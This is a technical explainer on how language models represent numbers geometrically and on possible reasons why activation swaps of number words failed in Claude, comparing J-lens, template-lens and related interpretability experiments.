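The design of the network also matters. The LSTM's score rose from chance to 39 for the last digit and 85 for odd and even when the researchers added residual connections, which let each layer add to a running vector as a transformer does. The optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights during training, had a smaller effect. The transformer scored 85 with an optimiser called Muon and 72 with the more common AdamW, but Mamba-2 did slightly better with AdamW.

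Larger models also learn remainders that have no obvious connection with decimal notation. The probe for remainders after division by 7 was at chance on Llama-3-8B but scored 84 on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The ablations don't explain how a model learns to encode these remainders.

### When addition itself produces the code

A model can also learn the code from arithmetic alone. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch only on addition, with a token for every number from 0 to 999. Probes could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly when the numbers had up to nine digits, and so up to three tokens, but stayed near chance when every number and every sum fitted into a single token.

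In long addition, encoding remainders after dividing by 2, 5 and 10 helps the model find the right token, because each token wraps round at 1,000. In 2,700 + 1,600 = 4,300, the last tokens are 700 and 600, which add up to 1,300, so the model has to write 300 and carry 1. Since 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000, the wrap leaves those remainders unchanged. The remainder after dividing by 3 changes from 1 for 1,300 to 0 for 300. In single-token addition, no sum exceeds 999, so nothing wraps. The vectors the model learned there varied with the optimiser and the random starting point.

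The base in which numbers are written also affects which codes form. Training on sums in base 15 produced codes for remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, but training in base 16 produced no readable code for any of the remainders tested. The researchers think this is because 10 and 15 split into two factors with no common divisor (2 × 5 and 3 × 5), whereas 16 does not.

Models can therefore learn the same periods in at least two ways, from ordinary text or from worked sums. A commercial language model reads both, so finding the code in it doesn't show which was responsible. The two may also reinforce each other. When the researchers later taught addition to their text-trained models, the one trained on unaltered text learned much faster than the one trained on text with randomly drawn numbers. The digit code may not explain that difference, because the random numbers would also have destroyed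 anything else the model could have learned about numbers from text.

These experiments measured the embeddings of numerals. The word "five" has its own statistics, and none of the tests covered it.

### Sharing a small space

Another account starts from the fact that a model has fewer dimensions than concepts to represent. In the usual picture of superposition, overlap between concepts is noise, so a model should keep its vectors as close to perpendicular as it can. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) noted that correlated features sometimes merge instead, and Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) developed this into an explanation for circles and clusters in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*.

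They trained an autoencoder, a small network that squeezes its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. The input was a list of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage from Wikipedia. If f_j is 1 when word j is present and 0 when it is absent, the network rebuilds word i as

f̂_i = ReLU( ‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i )

Here w_i is the word's vector, b_i is a constant, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The sum in the middle is the interference from other words. If "Christmas" and "December" have a positive dot product, a passage that contains both gets a higher value for "Christmas" than its own vector alone would give it. This overlap helps because the two words tend to appear together.

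With 1,000 dimensions for the 10,000 words, the months formed a circle, and words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months they occur with. Sharing dimensions also allows smaller weights. Storing d words separately at full strength needs weights with a total squared length of about d, while storing them in m shared dimensions needs only about m. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, therefore favours sharing. In the experiments, clusters of related words faded as the network got more dimensions, and came back when the researchers added weight decay.

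A smaller experiment with 12 artificial features, correlated in a cycle like the months, shows that the geometry depends on how many dimensions the network has. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it put them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With 12, it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction.

Prieto et al. and Karkada et al. agree that correlations produce the circle, and their mathematics is almost the same when a model has few dimensions. They predict different results when it has many. Word2vec is trained to match co-occurrence scores, so its circle remains however many dimensions it has. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct each word separately, so it should lose the circle when it has enough dimensions to do so. A language model has to do some of both, and comparing the month circle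 in models that differ only in width would show which account fits better.

Correlations may not fully explain the geometry of numbers. Prieto and colleagues distinguish features that encode whether something is present from features that encode a value, and they use value features to explain structure that appears without any correlations. A quantity such as five is plausibly encoded by a value feature.

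### Distance along a curve

Word counts can explain why a curve exists, but it helps to know what a curve preserves. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as the number of months from one month to another. They assume that each value has its own point on a continuous curve and that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity depends only on the distance d between them:

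cosine similarity = g(d²)

From this they prove that the length of any path along the curve is proportional to the length of the corresponding path through the concept, with the factor √(−2g′(0)). For example, on an ideal circle of months with radius one, two months d apart are separated by an angle of πd/6. For small d, the cosine of this angle is about 1 − (πd/6)²/2, so g′(0) is −(π/6)²/2 and the factor is π/6, or about 0.52. Each month therefore covers an arc of length 0.52, which is one twelfth of the circumference.

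The result holds even if the curve twists through many dimensions, because distances along the curve remain faithful even when straight-line distances mislead. For the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, the order along the curve matched the true order almost perfectly (rank correlation above 0.99). Modell and colleagues also showed that the month and weekday circles in Mistral, which look flat in two dimensions, bend into a third.

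They suggest that the bending is useful. The next layer of a model starts with linear operations, and along a straight line the result of a linear operation can only rise or only fall, so it can't separate the middle from both ends. In the horseshoe above, the second coordinate is positive at both ends and negative in the middle, so one linear step can tell them apart, and more bends allow more distinctions of this kind.

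Models may well benefit from this, but the bends can be explained without that benefit. The word vectors that Karkada and colleagues studied also have bends, even though no later layers use those vectors. The ablations on numbers are better evidence that a task can shape a code, because the code appeared or disappeared depending on whether the sums required it.

### A shape that the model may not use

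Text statistics can predict that a circle will form, but not whether later layers use it. In Llama-3.1-8B, co-occurrence counts predict a circle for the months, and the model has one, yet Feucht and colleagues found that it adds months in base 10. This method can't be predicted from how often "August" occurs near "February". The statistics also don't determine at which layer a model reads a concept, or whether editing it there would change the answer.

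In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether reshaping a model's activations improves its answers. Llama-3.1-8B got 36.3% right when asked which month comes a given number of months, up to 95, after another. They then trained a small add-on to the model without correcting its answers. The training only pulled the layer 18 activations for both the starting month and the number of months to add towards ideal circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, about the same as the 71.9% from ordinary training on the right answers.

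Training towards the ideal circular shape evidently changed other parts of the activation as well, and the model needed those changes to do the arithmetic correctly. When the researchers copied only the improved circles back into the original model, accuracy rose from 36.3% to just 37.3%. Copying the same number of random directions did no better. Copying the 16 directions that the training had changed most recovered most of the gain.

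## Does geometry explain why number words resisted the swap?

Geometry may explain part of the failure, but the curved shape of number codes is one of the weaker explanations. The swap more likely moved the activation in a poor direction or changed a copy of the number that Claude wasn't using. Timing and the choice of prompts may also have contributed. Anthropic's researchers proposed two of the six explanations in the table, and the others are inferences from related experiments. No published experiment has tested any of the six on the failed trials, and several could be true together.

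| Explanation | Source | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude handles small integers outside the J-space | Anthropic's researchers | Editing the rest of the activation changes the answer, even with the J-space held fixed |
| The J-lens vector for "five" doesn't match Claude's working code for five | Anthropic's researchers | One better vector works for all four number functions |
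| The activation holds the number in several codes at once | Inference | Editing one code does little, but editing them together changes the answer |
| Claude finds the answer before the edited layers | Inference | The same kind of edit works in earlier layers |
| A straight edit leaves the curve on which numbers lie | Inference | An edit that lands on the curve works where the swap fails |
| The number prompts were harder, or the words rarer | Inference | The gap between categories shrinks when the prompts are matched |

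### Wrong direction or too short a step

Suppose a prompt contains "five" and the swap should turn it into "eight". Let n be the full difference between the activations that the two words produce in the same sentence. The swap moves the activation a distance s along some direction u of length one. If κ is the cosine similarity between u and n, the squared distance still to go is

‖n − s u‖² = ‖n‖² − 2sκ‖n‖ + s²

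The remaining squared distance is smallest when s = κ‖n‖, where it equals (1 − κ²)‖n‖². The edit can therefore reduce the squared distance by at most a fraction κ². The table shows the reduction for steps of different lengths.

| κ | Half the best step | Best step | Twice the best step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 64% | 0% |
| 1 | 75% | 100% | 0% |

Doubling a step brings the activation closer only if the original step was less than two thirds of the best length. Doubling can correct a step that is too short, but it doesn't change the step's direction, so at κ = 0.3 no strength closes more than 9% of the gap.

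Doubling the strength made more of Claude's swaps succeed, so some of the original steps were evidently too short. Number words had the lowest loading, so their steps were probably short too. A step that is only a tenth of the right length would still be 80% too short after doubling. But the team behind Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, an online tool for trying the method on open models, found that swaps on smaller models were easy to make too strong.

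How close an edit comes to the needed change doesn't fully determine its effect, because later layers may read only a few directions. Suppose the needed change is (1, 3), but the later layers read only the first coordinate. An edit of (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.32 with the needed change and closes just 10% of the squared distance, but it makes the full change in the coordinate those layers read. An edit of (0, 3) leaves that coordinate unchanged, even though it has a cosine of 0.95 and closes 90%. The two-hop prompts are a real example, because swapping the J-space part of each concept's vector changed the answer on 61% of trials, although that part held only 10–15% of the variance (equivalent to a cosine of 0.32 to 0.39).

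A low κ for number words would therefore not prove that the swap had to fail. κ would still be worth measuring, since it takes only two activations and two J-lens vectors for each pair of words. If κ were as high for numbers as for countries, researchers could vary the edit strength in small steps to find out whether the edits were too weak.

### Does Claude handle small integers outside the J-space?

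*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers some evidence that geometry explains the resistance, at least in arithmetic. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Anthropic's researchers built an attribution graph, a map of which parts of the model's activations influence which others. They divided each activation into a few J-lens vectors and a remainder, then traced how each part influenced the next layers.

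The graph included J-lens vectors for the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49, but not for the 2 or the 7. The 2 contributed only through the remainder at its own position. The J-space seems to have held part of the 7, because swapping its J-lens vector made the answer implied by the swap more likely. The researchers could trace no influence from the 4 to the 21. "Seventeen" appeared in the graph and had some influence on the 21, but swapping it made almost no difference to the answer. A number can therefore be visible in the J-space even though the model mainly uses another copy.

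The absence of "2" from such a graph is weaker evidence than the failed swaps. An activation can be divided into J-lens vectors in more than one way, and most of the influence on the output came through the part of the activation that those vectors left out.

In another test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths word problems, this did much more damage when the model had to answer directly than when it could write out its steps. This would make sense if Claude uses the J-space to hold intermediate results but can carry out each simple step elsewhere.

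Claude does sometimes put small integers in the J-space. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens list showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". So the explanation has to be narrower. Claude may keep a small integer outside the J-space when a prompt states it and asks for a familiar fact about it, but put it in the J-space when it has to work the number out.

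The country swaps are a problem even for this version of the explanation. Claude can recall a single fact about a country without using the J-space, yet swapping the country's J-lens vector usually changed the answer. So a route outside the J-space isn't enough to make a swap fail. For the number swaps to fail, the copy of the number outside the J-space would also have to affect the answer more than the edited copy inside it.

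In a test on unstated concepts, the researchers held the J-space coordinates fixed and swapped the rest of each concept's vector, which changed only 6% of answers. If the same test on number words changed well over 6% of answers, that would be strong evidence that Claude computes with these numbers outside the J-space.

### Is the vector for "five" the wrong one?

The J-lens has one vector for each token, but many concepts have no token of their own. In J-lens lists, the idea of a prompt injection appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", and "blackmail" as "black". Number words have a different problem, because the vocabulary may contain "five", "Five" and "5" as separate tokens, each with its own vector, and none of these vectors necessarily matches the quantity.

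Swapping one form of a number leaves the others largely in place. In other experiments, Anthropic's researchers swapped related words together, such as "big" and "bigger", or every count from 40 to 49. An easy first test would be to swap all the common forms of a number at once.

Averaging might also make the vector for "five" inaccurate. Too little text is unlikely to be the reason, because the J-lens did better than the older lenses with as few as ten passages and improved only modestly with up to 1,000. But more text can't help if the effect of "five" on the output differs from one context to another.

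The template lens finds vectors from contexts instead of gradients. The researchers chose about 12,700 common words. For each word w, they had Claude write short passages on varied topics that lead up to w but stop just before it. They ran the model on these passages and averaged its activations at the last position. Write μ_w for this average, μ for the average over all the words and Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations. The vector for w is

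t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. Multiplying the difference of means, μ_w − μ, by the inverse matrix shrinks it along directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. Suppose the difference is (4, 1), the variances are 16 and 0.25, and λ is negligible. The vector becomes (4/16, 1/0.25), or (0.25, 4). The first coordinate shifted more, but it often varies by that much, whereas a shift of 1 is large for the second.

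This has a mathematical connection with the J-lens. Let g(x) be the probability that the model says w next when its activation is x. If activations followed a normal distribution, a result known as Stein's lemma would give

E[ ∇g(x) ] = Σ⁻¹ E[ g(x)(x − μ) ]

The left side is the average gradient, which is close to what the J-lens computes. The right side averages the activations, giving more weight to those where w is likely, and then applies the same inverse matrix. Real activations aren't normally distributed, so the two methods give different vectors.

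The template lens worked well on longer names. The model answered "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. When the researchers swapped the template vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the answer changed to "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors for the opening fragments of the two names didn't have this effect.

They then tested 126 prompts whose unstated concepts took between one and four tokens. The J-lens found short concepts well but did much worse on longer ones, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Swaps between 112 pairs of concepts showed the same pattern. For single-token concepts, template swaps did slightly better than J-lens swaps on these pairs and slightly worse on the original 50 two-hop prompts. "Five" is a single token, so these results give little reason to expect that swapping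 it would work with the template lens.

The template lens also has faults. Its lists sometimes show the final answer in early layers and miss the intermediate concept. In the last layer, the model's next word was in the top ten only 67% of the time. A few words ranked highly in many texts where they were irrelevant.

For number words, the template vector's most important limit is that all the passages for "five" lead up to the word "five", so the vector still reflects saying the word. Using this vector might help if averaging over gradients had blurred the J-lens vector, but it may not help if Claude represents the quantity differently from the word. To test that, researchers would need a difference of means from texts that imply five without leading up to the word, such as descriptions of the fingers on one hand.

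Comparing the J-lens vector, the template vector and the quantity vector on all four number functions would distinguish between these possibilities. If only the quantity vector works, the word vectors were the problem. If each function needs its own vector, Claude probably has no single code for five that all four functions use.

The last outcome would point to another limitation that the researchers acknowledge. A J-lens list is a collection of separate words, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show what the eight refers to. Adding more words to the vocabulary wouldn't change that. A five may be a count, an operand or an answer, and Hu and colleagues found that models place numbers along different directions in different tasks.

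### Several codes for one number

A model can encode a number's size, its last digit and whether it is odd or even along different directions. An edit that changes only one of these codes leaves the others at their values for the old number. If m codes are at right angles to one another and contribute equally to the difference between two numbers, an edit to a single code has κ = 1/√m. It closes 1/m of the squared distance between the numbers, or 25% if there are four codes.

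A number word with several codes could still be swapped along one line, because the full difference between "five" and "eight" is a single vector that changes all of them. The codes can help explain why number words resisted the swap only if the J-lens vectors capture some codes and miss the rest.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows how a partial edit could fail. The researchers examined a unit that responds when the sum of two numbers ends in 95. The unit comes from a transcoder, a network trained to imitate one of the model's multilayer perceptrons with parts that are easier to interpret. The researchers compared the vector this unit reads with the J-lens directions for the numbers from 0 to 999. The vector matched the directions for every number ending in 5 and for numbers whose last two digits are close to 95. Only numbers ending in 95 fit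 both patterns well.

An edit that changed the last digit but not the approximate size would give such a unit only part of the input it needs. The unit for the new answer might then stay inactive, while the unedited codes continued to push the model toward the old answer. Similarly, in Gemma, most of the effect appeared only when both halves of the number code changed together.

However, the same unit is evidence against the idea that J-lens vectors fail to capture number codes, because both patterns were visible through the lens. The unit also comes from two-digit addition, and a model may not use the same codes for a word such as "five".

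Wang and Reid found that Ouro spreads information about a concept over several directions. Using the 42 prompts that the model answered correctly, they removed lens directions in only the second of its four loops. All 42 answers stayed correct when they removed the direction of the concept named in each prompt, but only six did when they removed the ten directions that best fitted each activation. The first result alone would have suggested that the loop didn't matter.

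These prompts covered countries, months, animals and numbers, so the redundancy isn't specific to numbers, and country swaps worked despite it. Geometry could explain the difference between categories only if number codes were more spread out than country codes, or matched their J-lens vectors less well.

Partial edits should also sometimes produce mixed answers. When Zhou and colleagues removed one of the codes that GPT-2-XL used for addition, the model often got the last digit right but the size wrong, or the reverse. Failed swaps on Claude usually left the original answer in first place. This is mild evidence against partial edits, though very small ones could also leave the original answer first.

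Distributed alignment search could test the explanation more directly. Researchers could use it to swap number words with one direction, then two, four and eight, and do the same for countries. If countries need only one direction but numbers need eight, the explanation would be right. The test should cover many number words, such as "one" to "twenty", and hold some out for checking. With only the original four, the differences within one prompt span at most three dimensions, so a small subspace would always seem sufficient.

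### Had the model already found the answer?

A swap can't change the answer if the model has already looked it up and no longer uses the number. Anthropic's researchers edited a band of intermediate layers, and J-lens vectors are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. The swap would therefore not affect a fact that Claude retrieves before the edited layers.

Studies of other models suggest that addition usually happens later than that. GPT-J starts to produce the sum about halfway through its layers, and Llama-3.1-8B combines a month with a number of months in layer 18 of 32. But these tasks have two inputs, which attention first has to bring together. The model could answer a question that depends on only one number, such as what comes after five, in an earlier layer, because it may be able to retrieve the answer at the word "five".

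Ouro finds answers early. According to Wang and Reid, the original answer already had a median rank between 1 and 3 in every category by the end of the first loop, before any of their edits began. Yet 33 of the 48 country swaps still worked, so a model can evidently replace an answer it already ranks highly. For timing to explain why no number swaps worked, number answers would have to be harder to replace, or the model would have to stop using the number sooner than it stops using the country.

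Researchers could measure this by copying the whole activation for "eight" into a prompt containing "five", one layer at a time and only at the number word. The last layer where the copy changes the answer is the last one where the model still depends on the activation at that word. If that layer comes before the edited layers for numbers but not for countries, timing would be a good explanation. Researchers would also have to check the end of the prompt, since attention may have moved the number there before the model worked out the answer.

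### Can a straight edit land on a curve?

Curvature is a weak explanation for why number words resisted the swap, because a swap can move one point on a circle exactly onto another. When the two vectors have equal length, the swap acts as a reflection. On a circle with period 10, for example, 3 is at (−0.31, 0.95) and 7 is at (−0.31, −0.95). The direction from 3 to 7 is vertical, so the swap reverses the sign of the second coordinate and moves 3 onto 7. The midpoint between them, (−0.31, 0), lies inside the circle, but the swap never puts the activation there.

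The same is true of any two points at the same distance from the origin, however much the curve between them bends. If the circle's centre moves up to (0, 1), then 3 is at (−0.31, 1.95) and 7 is at (−0.31, 0.05). The reflection now moves 3 in the right direction but 2 units too far, to (−0.31, −1.95).

Curvature matters more when an edit moves a representation gradually, as in the experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues, than when it swaps one concept for another outright. Researchers have swapped weekdays, which lie on a circle, and character counts, which lie on a curve through six dimensions, so a curved shape alone doesn't prevent a swap.

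A more serious concern is that an edit can combine values that never occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof for natural activations that fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The only shape that always avoids this is a box with its sides parallel to the axes. In a model's representation of a number, changing the last digit but not the size could create a similar mismatch, even if each part looks normal on its own.

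The researchers also compared edited activations with natural ones for difference-of-means edits, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search. With all three methods, the edited activations differed from the natural ones by more than natural activations differ from one another.

Some of these differences are harmless. Moving along a direction that the next layers ignore doesn't change their output. Other differences can mislead. One artificial example is a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, and inputs from class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B input changed the network's decision to A, as intended, but it did so by activating the third unit, which no natural input activates. In an extended version of the network, the same edit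 produced a third class, C, when the context changed.

In the misleading examples, the edit changed the output, so this work casts more doubt on successful swaps than on failed ones. When a swap failed, Claude usually gave the correct answer for the original concept, which suggests that it was still working normally. If the number swaps had pushed it into a strange state, one might expect strange answers.

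To check this, researchers could measure how far each swapped activation lies from the model's natural activations for the target, and compare the distances for numbers and countries. They could then move the number edits onto the natural set and run the prompts again. They could do this with a penalty that Grant and colleagues added to distributed alignment search, which pulls each edited activation towards the average natural activation with the intended values. On a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty made the edited activations more natural without reducing the success rate. On artificial data, edits that stayed closer to natural activations also worked better on new classes. If such edits succeed on number words where ordinary ones fail, unnatural activations would be part of the reason the swap failed.

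### Were the number prompts harder?

The simplest version of this explanation, that Claude didn't know the answers, is unlikely because failed swaps usually left the correct original answer ranked first. Rarity is also an unpromising explanation, since small number words are very common. Rohweder and colleagues also found almost no link between how often a subject appeared in training text and how well their linear formula predicted facts about it.

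The number prompts could still have been harder to change. A swap counts as a success only if the new answer scores highest, so the swap has to overcome the original answer's lead. If it raises the new answer's score by 5 relative to the original's, it succeeds when the original was ahead by 4 but fails when the original was ahead by 9. Answers to familiar number questions may have an especially large lead.

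The scoring may also have favoured some categories. If two countries are on the same continent, a swap that does nothing still leaves the right answer for the target, and would count as a success unless the researchers made an exception. This can happen with questions about continents and languages, but not capitals. No number-word swap succeeded, which suggests that the functions used for numbers didn't have shared answers. If one function had been whether the number is odd or even, at least four of its twelve swaps would have counted as successes without any change in the answer. Such successes can't explain why all the number swaps failed, but they could exaggerate the gap between numbers and the other categories.

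A fairer comparison would use the same kind of question for different categories, such as which number comes after five and which month comes after May. Researchers could choose prompts where the model favors the original answer by a similar margin and no two concepts share an answer. They could then report how much of that margin each swap removed, as well as whether the answer changed. If swaps still removed much more of the margin for months than for numbers, prompt difficulty would not explain the difference.
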